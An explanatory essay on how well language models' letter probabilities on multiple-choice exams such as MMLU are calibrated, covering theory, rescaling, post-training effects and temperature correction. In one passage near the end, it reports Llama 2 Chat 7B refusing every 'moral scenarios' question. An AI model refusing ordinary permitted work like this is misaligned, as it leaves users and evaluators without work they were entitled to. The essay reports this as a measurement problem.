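This test is also weak evidence about exams. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a lettered question. A ten-percentage-point error on all of those tokens would raise the average loss by about 0.00000002 nats, which is too small for this test to detect. Training does adjust the model whenever such a token comes up, but the same parameters also have to fit everything else in the text. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model has to be locally optimal on each exam's kind of question, not just on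 average. They find this plausible if such questions make up a reasonable share of the training text.

GPT-3 was poorly calibrated in some MMLU subjects, where its confidence and accuracy differed by up to 24 points, even though OpenAI trained it on next-token prediction. A model that is 54% confident but right 30% of the time could lower its loss by about 0.12 nats per question by correcting its confidence, five times the reduction in the worked example. The correction should have been easy, since the model only has to adjust its prediction of one letter. If the theory is right, the most likely explanation is that nothing in GPT-3's training text was similar enough to those prompts.

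Theorem 7 defines loss and calibration over the same distribution *D*, so strictly speaking it implies nothing about the calibration on MMLU of a model pretrained on web text. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that models may behave "as if" they had trained on the test's distribution because the pretraining text is so large and varied.

To be calibrated on several kinds of question at once, a model also has to be able to tell them apart. The model in the previous section was overconfident on law and underconfident on psychology. To fix this, it would have to lower its confidence on law questions and raise it on psychology questions, which a language model can easily distinguish. So the theory predicts that calibration errors within each subject should shrink too, provided that the training text has enough law and psychology quizzes with answers.

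Solved examples may have helped in Kadavath and colleagues' tests partly because they make the prompt resemble a page of questions with answers. The model could have learned from such pages how often its top letter is right.

Even on a perfect sample of text, the model learns what the text contains, including its mistakes. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a precise version of this for recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current language models. Minimizing next-token loss gives a model whose output no checker below a certain size can distinguish from the training text by examining a limited number of tokens at a time. A model trained on text full of correct derivations that a small network can check will therefore write correct derivations, and by the same theorem, one trained on text full of a particular mistake would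 repeat it.

Errors in the training text can make a model underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a model can work out the right answer to some questions, but 10% of the answers in the text are random misprints. The model minimizes its loss by giving the right letter a probability of 0.9. On a test with a flawless answer key, it will then be underconfident, because it will get all of these questions right with only 90% confidence. Now suppose 80% of pages answer a question with "B" because of a popular misconception, when the right answer is "C". The model minimizes its loss by giving "B" a probability of 0.8, so on the test it will choose the wrong answer with 80% confidence.

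Published exams presumably have fewer wrong answers than the web, so I expect this to matter little for a medical licensing exam and more for TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a dataset where their theory doesn't guarantee calibration. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was well calibrated on it when the prompt included lettered options. That result is consistent with the theory but needs another explanation.

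### Calibration without self-knowledge

If all the assumptions hold, the model's letter probabilities match how often each letter follows in text of that kind. Each correction adjusts a probability that the network already computes, according to how often the letter turned out to be next, so the argument doesn't require the model to examine what it knows.

Like the random guesser, a predictor that always gives each token its overall frequency in the text is fully calibrated, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out. They also show how to separate calibration from knowledge. For a context *X*, a next token *Y* and a prediction *q<sub>X</sub>*, the loss is

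$$L = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X) + \text{calibration error}$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The second is the information in the context that the model's prediction misses. The guesser, which puts 0.25 on each of four letters, has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, per question. If each question has one definite answer and every letter is right equally often, all of that loss is in the second term. The corrections in Theorem 7 can reduce only the third term, so the model has to learn to use more of the information in the context to reduce the second.

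A model can learn to give useful probabilities without assessing its own knowledge. For example, on exams where the longest of four options is right 40% of the time, a program that looks only at option length could give the longest option 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. It would be calibrated and beat random guessing, but its 0.4 would reflect only how people write exams. A language model has far better clues, including facts about Mercury, and using any clue that helps predict the letter lowers its log loss.

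In the planet question, the argument applies most directly to the raw letter probability of 0.30. If "A" was the model's most probable token, this is one of the contexts where the top token gets a probability of 0.30, and across those contexts the top token should come next about 30% of the time. The argument applies less directly to the 0.75 that researchers usually report, because they get it by discarding the 0.60 that the model gave to everything other than the four letters and rescaling the rest.

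## What the fixed list of options and the rescaling contribute

Rescaling the letter probabilities in the planet question raises the confidence in "A" from 0.30 to 0.75. If the model answers 75% of such questions correctly, it looks badly underconfident when judged by the raw probability and perfectly calibrated when judged by the rescaled one, although its output is the same. Some of the good calibration on lettered questions therefore comes from the scoring and the layout, and several studies have varied these while keeping the model fixed.

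### The answer and the form of the reply

He and colleagues split the uncertainty in a letter's probability into two parts. Answer uncertainty is about which option to choose. Format uncertainty is about how to begin the reply, which might be with a letter or with something like "Let's think step by step". For a question *x* and a reply *y* in format *F*,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

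where *p*(*F* | *x*) is the total probability of all replies in that format. The formula is exact if every reply has only one format. In the planet question, 0.30 = 0.75 × 0.40, where 0.40 is the total for the four letters. Rescaling leaves only the answer part, 0.75.

He et al. used the raw letter probability as the confidence, without rescaling it. They tested base Llama and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, including MMLU. Without solved examples, the letters had a low total probability, so the models looked underconfident and the ECE was high. Five examples raised the total and greatly reduced the ECE, especially in the large models.

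An opening bracket had a similar effect. In a second version of the prompt, He and colleagues labelled the options "(A)" to "(D)" and ended with "Answer: (", which makes a letter the natural next token. With this prompt, adding examples changed the ECE much less. The bracket contains no information about which option is correct, so it can only have helped by settling the form of the reply.

He and colleagues then assume that a base model's answer uncertainty is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that examples mostly settle the answer format. This assumption fitted Llama 2 70B, their largest base model, best. Results for a later model support it. *Mind the Gap* rescaled the probabilities over the letters, which removes format uncertainty without any examples. With this rescaling, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.0050 on MMLU without examples and 0.0037 with five,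 so there was almost no calibration error left for the examples to reduce.

Müller and colleagues found that the total probability a model put on the four letters depended mainly on how well the prompt suited the model. They had expected raw probabilities to be useful because a model that is unsure of the answer could put less probability on all four letters. The table gives the average total for base models and for models post-trained to follow instructions. All four prompt layouts included three solved examples.

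| Layout of the prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions and headings | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Plain text ending in "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Detailed instructions, ending in "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Answer between special tags | 0.16 | 0.26 |

A low total limits how well calibrated the raw probabilities can be. A model's average raw confidence can't be higher than the letters' average total, and the ECE can't be lower than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the average total is 0.24 and the model gets 70% of the questions right, its ECE is at least 0.46. Rescaling removes this limit, and it clearly improved the calibration of the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 24B in Müller and colleagues' tests.

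Rescaling also matters for some post-trained models. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the ECE with raw and with rescaled probabilities for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the results differed by more than 0.20 in 24% of them. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. Their average difference of 0.149 is somewhat inflated because they used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to mark it. With a single rule, it was 0.114. Prompts with solved examples were among those with the largest differences, so examples don't get every model to answer in the expected format.

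### Where rescaling goes wrong

Rescaled probabilities sum to one even when the model is about to write an answer that isn't on the list. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a prompt that leads to this. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right from a short note, and allowed only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

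In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability that rounded to 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths, because it was answering the quoted question first. Rescaling over the five numbers still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49 for predicting whether a reader would be right, which is no better than chance. The average rose to 0.62 when the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

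Guo, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking how much probability the permitted answers hold before rescaling, and treat a total below one half as a warning sign. Rescaled numbers can still be useful below that level. In another test, they had the same three models judge whether their own answers to MMLU questions were true. "True" and "False" together typically held less than a billionth of the probability. The raw probability of "True" was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but rescaling it against "False" gave an AUROC of 0.66 on these questions and 0.86 on trivia questions. The base models that put 24% of their probability on the letters also fall below one half, but their total is far higher than the totals in this test.

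The letter "A" is also an English word, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that a reply can begin with it for purely grammatical reasons. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.30 on "A" in the planet question belongs to replies such as "A planet close to the Sun has a short year". Only the other 0.20 is a choice of option A, so the confidence should be 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Rescaling gives 0.75 because it can't separate the two uses of the token. The paper addresses this by starting the reply with fixed text that leads up to a letter.

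Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of the space before the letter either. *Mind the Gap* rescaled the probabilities whether or not the letter and its space formed one token, yet 12 of the 15 models had a lower ECE on MMLU when they did. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE fell from 0.0258 to 0.0050 and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%.

A likely reason is that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, normally join the space to the letter, so a separate space followed by a lone letter is unusual for the model. This fits the theory that pretraining calibrates a model on text like its training text.

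### One token for every wording

When a model scores the options by their wording instead of by letter, competition between wordings can affect its answer as well as its confidence. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that a model can choose a wrong option because the right one loses probability to wordings that aren't on the list.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes each option as having a set of synonyms, only one of which is on the list. The others may take probability away from the listed one, but this can't change the model's answer if the total probability outside the list is smaller than the difference in probability between the top two options.

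Rescaling can still distort the confidence. Suppose the planet question offers only Mercury and Venus, and the researcher scores the names instead of the letters. "Mercury" gets 0.60, "Venus" gets 0.25 and other text gets 0.15. Mercury wins even if all the other text means Venus, because 0.15 is less than the 0.35 gap between the two names. Rescaling gives Mercury a confidence of 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. But the confidence should be 0.75 if the other text consists entirely of different wordings of "Mercury", and 0.60 if it consists entirely of different wordings of "Venus". The rescaled confidence may therefore be up to 11 percentage points too high.

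Letters avoid this competition, but the model has to connect each letter with the option beside it. A task used by He and colleagues requires little else. The question names an English word, and the model has to give the letter of the option that contains it. Without examples, the first Llama model with 7 billion parameters got only 70.3% right. Guo, Zhang and colleagues mention a similar failure that Robinson and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability for both orders of the same list, so it must have been wrong at least once.

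Errors in matching an answer to its letter affect the letter probabilities, just as gaps in knowledge do. If a model always identifies Mercury correctly but finds the right letter only 70% of the time, a calibrated confidence in the letter is 0.70. A researcher who sees only that number can't tell whether the model doesn't know the astronomy or has trouble finding the letter for its answer.

Newer models are better at this step. *Mind the Gap* shuffled the options in five ways, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 62.9% and 64.0%, with an ECE between 0.0041 and 0.0064. But moving the list in front of the question lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 48.0%, perhaps because the model then has to process the options before it has the question.

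The ECE rose only to 0.0274 after this change. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was within about three points of 48%. The model's confidence therefore fell almost as far as its accuracy, even though the questions were the same. This is good evidence that letter probabilities reflect the model's difficulty with the layout as well as its knowledge of the subject.

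### The floor under guesses

A list of options also makes it easier to be calibrated about guesses. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It knows 60 of the answers and gives each a probability of 1. It has no idea about the other 40, so it gives every option 0.25, gets about 10 right and is perfectly calibrated.

Without the options, the model can still answer 60 of the questions, but it has to generate its own candidate answers for the other 40. Suppose its most probable candidate for each of those 40 gets a probability of 0.30, and these candidates are right 2% of the time.

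| | Four options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 40 guesses | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the 40 guesses | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Average confidence, all 100 answers | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, all 100 answers | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 |

The model has the same knowledge in both columns. The slightly higher confidence in the free-text guesses doesn't explain the difference in overconfidence. With the same confidence of 0.30, the model would have been overconfident by 5 points on the lettered guesses, compared with 28 points in free text.

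A blind guess among *n* options is right with probability 1/*n*, so confidence in it can exceed its accuracy by at most 1 − 1/*n*. With four options, the maximum is 75 percentage points. In the free-text example it's 98 points, and it approaches 100 when a guess is almost never right.

Few models would be fully confident in a blind guess, so these maximums matter less than what happens when a model spreads its probability out. With four options, a model that spreads it evenly is calibrated. In free text, a calibrated model would have to give its top guess a probability of 0.02 and so divide its probability among at least 50 answers, but the question doesn't show how many answers are plausible.

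*Mind the Gap* includes a real model that comes close to the random guesser. GPT-Neo 2.7B, an early open base model, got 24.4% of MMLU questions right and had an ECE of 0.041. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B got 82.6% right but had an ECE of 0.049, so by ECE alone it looks slightly worse than GPT-Neo.

A fixed list and rescaling don't guarantee good calibration. When *Mind the Gap* scored the answer letter without the space before it, GPT-Neo's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12, though its accuracy was almost the same as with the space. T5, which was also close to guessing in the 2020 tests, was badly calibrated. The 75-point maximum applies only to blind guesses, so a list doesn't limit how overconfident a model can be in a popular misconception.

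### Closed answer sets without letters

If a fixed list and rescaling were enough, models should also be well calibrated when researchers use both without letters. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested this in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* with 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. For each candidate answer they wrote a complete statement, for example "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They computed the probability of each whole statement and rescaled these probabilities over the candidates. They took the most probable statement as the model's answer and its rescaled probability as the confidence. They never gave the model the list of candidates.

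Most models were overconfident. The table shows four base models. The calibration error is a version of ECE with 20 bins that each hold the same number of answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 15.6% | 0.299 |
| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 |
| Gemma 2B | 50.0% | 0.113 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 0.077 |

Scoring whole statements can turn several mild preferences into a strong one. Suppose two statements differ only in a name that is three tokens long, and each token of the first statement's name is twice as probable as its counterpart in the second. The first statement is then eight times as probable as the second, and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives it a confidence of 8/9, or about 0.89.

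Kissling and colleagues also tried averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. This reduced the calibration error, but it also reduced accuracy, and the confidence of OPT 1.3B never rose above 0.5. A model that is usually wrong can easily have a low calibration error if its confidence is always low.

Wording was another cause of overconfidence. Kissling and colleagues phrased each fact in five ways and reduced the model's confidence whenever different phrasings led to different answers. This cut the calibration error of OPT 6.7B from 0.154 to 0.024. Answering with a single letter avoids competition between wordings of an option, but in this study the wording of the sentence around the answer also made a large difference.

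Adding options can reduce calibration error, even though it raises the maximum overconfidence of a blind guess, as in the guessing example. Kissling and colleagues took facts with 60 candidate answers and sampled shorter lists from them. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, the calibration error fell considerably as the researchers added options, because confidence dropped faster than accuracy. For some other models, including Qwen3.5 4B, accuracy dropped faster at first, so the error rose before it fell. The larger models did not improve further beyond 15 to 20 options.

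Rescaling divides each option's probability by the total for the whole list, so confidence falls as the list gets longer. If one option is ten times as probable as each of its rivals, its confidence is 0.91 with one rival, 0.71 with four and 0.34 with 19. Calibration improves if the model was overconfident on the short list and its accuracy falls more slowly than its confidence.

Four is therefore an unfavourable number of options for this kind of scoring. Kissling and colleagues also used FACTOR, a test based on Wikipedia in which each passage has one true continuation and three false ones. Ten base models had an average calibration error of 0.475 on it. Gemma 7B got 16.5% right, well below chance, and had an error of 0.740. This accuracy is so far below its 62.4% on the other facts that it may partly reflect a problem with the set-up. Six newer post-trained models had errors between 0.139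 and 0.284. They were probably underconfident, because a stricter measure of confidence made their errors larger.

To check whether the short list was responsible, Kissling and colleagues cut the lists for their own facts to five options. GPT-2 Large then got 49.0% right with an error of 0.33, close to OPT 6.7B's 49.3% and 0.323 on FACTOR.

Calibration can be much better on lettered questions with four options. In *Mind the Gap*, the base version of Llama 2 7B, which is about the same size as OPT 6.7B, had an ECE of 0.0115 on MMLU, although it got only 38.9% of the questions right. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain why OPT 6.7B's ECE was nearly 30 times as large. A short list and rescaling therefore can't be the whole explanation for good calibration on lettered questions. Letters don't guarantee good calibration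 either, since the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.204 on the same questions.

Kissling and colleagues' format has neither letters nor a visible list of options, so their results don't show which of the two matters more. But both BIG-Bench layouts that Kadavath and colleagues compared showed the list, so at least part of the advantage comes from answering with a letter.

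## What happens to letter probabilities after post-training

GPT-4's ECE rose about tenfold after post-training, and researchers have found similar increases in open-weight models, where they can also examine individual stages of training. Lettered options are therefore not enough to make a model calibrated, since the questions, letters and scoring stay the same and post-trained models are usually better than base models at replying with a letter.

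### Base and post-trained versions side by side

He and colleagues compared base Llama and Llama 2 models with Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, the chatbots built from them. Averaged over seven tasks, the chatbots had a higher ECE than their base models at every size. Solved examples, which had greatly improved the base models' calibration, hardly changed the chatbots' calibration.

Chatbots normally receive a question inside a chat template, which marks the user's text and the assistant's reply. The template might have caused the overconfidence, so *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six post-trained models on MMLU with and without it. The last column gives their accuracy with the template.

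| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, template | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% |

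On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from post-training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template, so a drop in accuracy doesn't explain the models' overconfidence.

### Which stage of training raises confidence

In post-training, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. The next stage, preference training, has several methods. PPO uses reinforcement learning to increase the reward the model's responses receive, and DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

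He and colleagues followed two models through these stages on MMLU, without solved examples. Zephyr started from Mistral 7B and went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO. Its confidence stayed about the same during fine-tuning and jumped with DPO. The fine-tuned Mistral, before DPO, was the only post-trained model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. Alpaca-Farm started from the first Llama 7B and used PPO instead of DPO, and its confidence rose at both stages.

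Preference training increased confidence in both pipelines, but supervised fine-tuning did so in only one. The pipelines differed in their base model, data and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison why supervised fine-tuning had different effects. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining but on different text, so it doesn't necessarily preserve calibration on exam questions. Both pipelines used free-form questions and answers, so the higher confidence on lettered exams was a side effect.

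Reinforcement learning has a more direct reason to produce overconfidence. Suppose "A" is right on 60% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, "B" is right on the rest, and a right answer earns one point. A model that chooses "A" with probability *π* earns on average

$$0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi$$

If "A" is correct 60% of the time, a calibrated model that chooses "A" with probability *π* = 0.6 earns an average of 0.52 points per question, while one that always chooses "A" earns 0.60. The reward is highest when *π* is 1, so this training pushes the model towards certainty even though "A" is wrong 40% of the time. Real rewards are more complicated, and developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

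To find out which kind of change causes the harm, He and colleagues trained the first Llama 7B to find the option that contains a given word, a task on which it had scored 70.3%. Some versions changed only the form of the reply, for instance from "It's (A)" to "(A)", some changed only which letter the model chose, and some changed both.

| What the training changed | Word task after supervised training | Word task after DPO | Effect on MMLU |
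|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the reply | 63.5% | 95.8% | Confidence and ECE close to the base model's with examples |
| Choice of letter | 100% | 100% | Overconfident |
| Both | 100% | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Using DPO to train the model's choice of letter produced the most overconfidence. High confidence is calibrated on the word task if the model always finds the right word, but that confidence carries over to MMLU, where the model is still often wrong. This experiment used a small model and an artificial task, so it shows that training on letter choices can cause overconfidence, but not how much such training contributes to overconfidence in commercial models.

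Preference training may not have to damage calibration. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) tested a modified objective with an adjustable setting. At a setting of 1, the method is the same as DPO, and the models were less calibrated than the base model on MMLU and TruthfulQA. As the setting increased, they soon became better calibrated than the base model, without losing accuracy. All these tests used the same letters and options, so the difference came from the training.

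### Repairing calibration with one temperature

If post-training only made the letter probabilities too extreme, a single correction might undo it. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on models they had post-trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

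A temperature *T* changes the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of option *i* to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the options. Suppose a post-trained model gives the four letters in the planet question probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.015 and 0.005. With *T* = 2.5 they become 0.66, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.08. "A" was 48 times as probable as "B" and is now 4.7 times as probable, but it's still first. Dividing two logits by the same positive number can't change which is larger, and softmax always gives the larger logit the higher probability. The model's answers and accuracy therefore stay exactly the same.

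However, temperature scaling can change the order of confidences across questions. On one question, suppose the model gives two options probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and the other options zero. On another, it gives its top option 0.90 and splits the rest equally among the other three. At *T* = 2.5, the first confidence falls to 0.69 and the second to 0.55, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC slightly on questions with more than two options.

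The temperature correction by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that their post-training mostly stretched the differences between logits. If post-training had multiplied every difference by exactly 2.5, dividing the logits by 2.5 would have restored the base model's probabilities. They called the test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

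He and colleagues found that the best temperature varied by task. For Llama 2 Chat 70B, they chose the temperature that brought the chatbot's probabilities closest to those of its base model. That temperature ranged from 1.25 on OpenbookQA, a science test, to 3.62 on a test of recognizing toxic comments, and was 2.27 on MMLU. This method matches the chatbot's confidence to the base model's, so it works only if the base model is well calibrated on the task.

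Differences between MMLU subjects were also large. The last column of the table uses a temperature fitted separately for each subject with this method.

| MMLU subject | ECE, no correction | ECE, *T* = 2.5 | ECE, fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| High-school psychology | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.047 |

The chatbot was badly overconfident on law but only slightly miscalibrated on psychology, so a temperature that improved calibration on law was too high for psychology. The fixed temperature of 2.5 increased the expected calibration error (ECE) in 15 of the 57 subjects.

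### Overconfident but still informative

Even without a correction, a post-trained model's confidence can help identify its mistakes. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Yi families. They used 21,407 questions from five tests and asked each in two phrasings. They let the model write its reply, found the letter in it, and took that letter's raw probability as the model's confidence.

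Most models were overconfident. They often gave their answer a probability above 0.95 when they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models weren't better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, *p* = 0.81). Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration errors than Llama 3 models with similar accuracy, which again suggests that training details matter more for calibration than ability does.

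Plaut and colleagues then used AUROC and the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones. The test estimates how likely chance alone would be to separate the two groups at least as well as the model did. For models that did well on the questions, the separation was too large to attribute to chance. More accurate models also had higher AUROC (*p* < 0.001), but they were not better calibrated.

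The separation was far from perfect. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, the average AUROC was 0.719 on ARC-Challenge, 0.685 on MMLU and only 0.579 on WinoGrande, where the model must work out whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to, though GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.777 on WinoGrande.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it's right and 0.8 whenever it's wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but if it's right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Anyone who read 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right would trust answers that are always wrong, but rejecting every answer with confidence below 0.85 would remove all the mistakes.

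Such a rule needs some questions with known answers to set the threshold. In the earlier version, Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions to set it and let the models decline to answer when their confidence was too low. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2, and declining 0. Llama 3 8B's score rose from −24.3 to 10.3 points per 100 questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 1.7 to 27.0. Falcon 7B's rose from −112.9 to −2.7, which is still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

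These results show that poor calibration isn't evidence that a model's letter probabilities contain no information about its mistakes. They don't show how much discrimination post-training destroys, because there are no scores from before post-training to compare. Plaut and colleagues left out the base models because many of them didn't reliably answer in the right format.

### When one letter gets nearly all the probability

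Müller and colleagues examined the distribution of letter probabilities as well as ECE in models from five providers. They found that many post-trained models put nearly all of their probability on one letter on almost every question, whether or not that letter was right. Mistral's post-trained models were an exception, though perhaps only when answering by letter. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which measured confidence in whole answers to 22,267 factual queries, reports that post-training raised Mistral Nemo's ECE from 0.017 to 0.264.

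When a model is almost certain of every answer, its ECE is roughly its error rate. A completely certain model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58.1% would have a top-option ECE of 0.419, and the post-trained Gemma's ECE was 0.421 with the chat template. Gemma 3 27B's was 0.245, compared with 0.255 for a completely certain model. Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.109, about half of the 0.207 it would have had with complete certainty. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but complete certainty would then give only about 0.21 for Gemma 3 4B, so the figures are probably for the top option.)

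This makes ECE misleading on easy tests. A model that is certain of every answer and gets 97% right has an ECE of just 0.03, but its confidence doesn't help identify the other 3%. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as the random guesser's. On a test where the model is still certain of every answer but gets only 60% right, its ECE rises to 0.40. Müller and colleagues therefore accompany the ECE with calibration plots, which show whether the confidences are bunched together.

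They also argue that a collapsed model can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so no temperature could repair it. They didn't test such a correction, and the results of Plaut and colleagues suggest that the argument is too strong. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same on a chart, but AUROC depends only on their order. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 would turn them into 0.86 and 0.98. If the model is right more often when its confidence is 0.9999, it can still partly separate right answers from wrong ones, and a temperature can make that visible. This has to be checked for each model, because spreading the numbers out won't help if the difference between them is just noise.

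### Letter probabilities after written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, and Müller and colleagues measured their letter probabilities at the end of the chain. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early, and almost all of their probability ended up on it. The DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 went through several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. These models were calibrated about as well as the base models or better, but their reasoning was considerably longer.

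Müller and colleagues think differences in training are the most plausible explanation, but they couldn't test this because the providers don't disclose enough about how they trained the models. The result for Magistral is also less reliable. Magistral often didn't stop reasoning, so the researchers cut it off and added a sentence telling it to choose a letter.

A letter probability measured after reasoning means something slightly different from one measured straight after the question. Suppose a model works through the planet question 100 times and concludes that the answer is Mercury in 75 of its chains and Venus in the other 25. Each time, it then assigns the matching letter a probability close to 1, although it chooses "A" only 75% of the time. That probability is a good prediction of the next token, because the chain has already stated the answer, but it doesn't reflect the uncertainty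 over which chain the model will write.

### When the first token isn't the answer

The usual letter test also assumes that the most probable letter is the answer the model would give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared that letter with the written answer for six post-trained models. They asked for only a single letter, took the most probable letter at the first position of the reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in the full written reply.

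| Model | MMLU accuracy, first token | MMLU accuracy, written answer | Questions where the two choices differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2% | 52.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 9.0% |

After post-training, the most probable letter at the first position may not match the answer the model writes. A chatbot may begin with "Sure!", for example, which leaves the letters to share the remaining probability at that position. Refusals also cause mismatches. Llama 2 Chat 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, apparently because of its safety training, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each one.

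A made-up example in the prompt could also shift the first token more than it shifted the written answer. On opinion questions, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat 70B an example whose answer was "C". The most probable first letter was then "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they only told the model to start with a letter. The choices in its written answers were spread more evenly.

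Later studies suggest that the problem is smaller when the prompt suits the model. In the tests by Plaut and colleagues, 87% of replies began with a letter in the requested form. With the layout that Müller and colleagues chose, instruction-tuned models had a 99% probability of starting a reply with one of the letters. The probability was only 70% for reasoning models with the same layout, and 0.2% with a layout that used special tags. Neither study repeated the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so a reply could still begin with one letter and then argue for another.

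A mismatch makes calibration harder to interpret, because the confidence may be for an answer the model wouldn't write. But a mismatch alone doesn't explain why post-trained models are overconfident. Plaut and colleagues took each letter from the model's own reply, and most of the models were still overconfident.

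## Experiments on whether the model knows the answer or only ranks the options

A model can choose "A" in the planet question just by rating Mercury above the other three planets. It might also accept Venus if shown that answer alone, and it might have been unable to predict, before reading the list, whether it could answer. Letter probabilities measure how a model ranks the listed options. Judging whether a single answer is true is a different ability, and so is predicting which questions the model can answer.

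Suppose a model rates each planet separately, giving a probability of 0.9 that Mercury is the right answer, 0.8 that Venus is, 0.3 for Mars and 0.1 for Jupiter. Only one planet can be right, so these numbers should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.1. Dividing each by 2.1 gives 0.43 for Mercury and 0.38 for Venus, which looks like reasonable uncertainty between the two. The rescaled numbers no longer show that the model rated both planets as very likely to be right.

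### Judging one option at a time

Kadavath and colleagues turned lettered questions into true/false ones. The planet question could become:

> Question: Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
> Proposed Answer: Venus
> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

They made two such questions from each original, one with the right option and one with a wrong option picked at random. They then compared the probability of "True" with how often the proposed answer was right. On BIG-Bench, the base model with 52 billion parameters was very well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar, and larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

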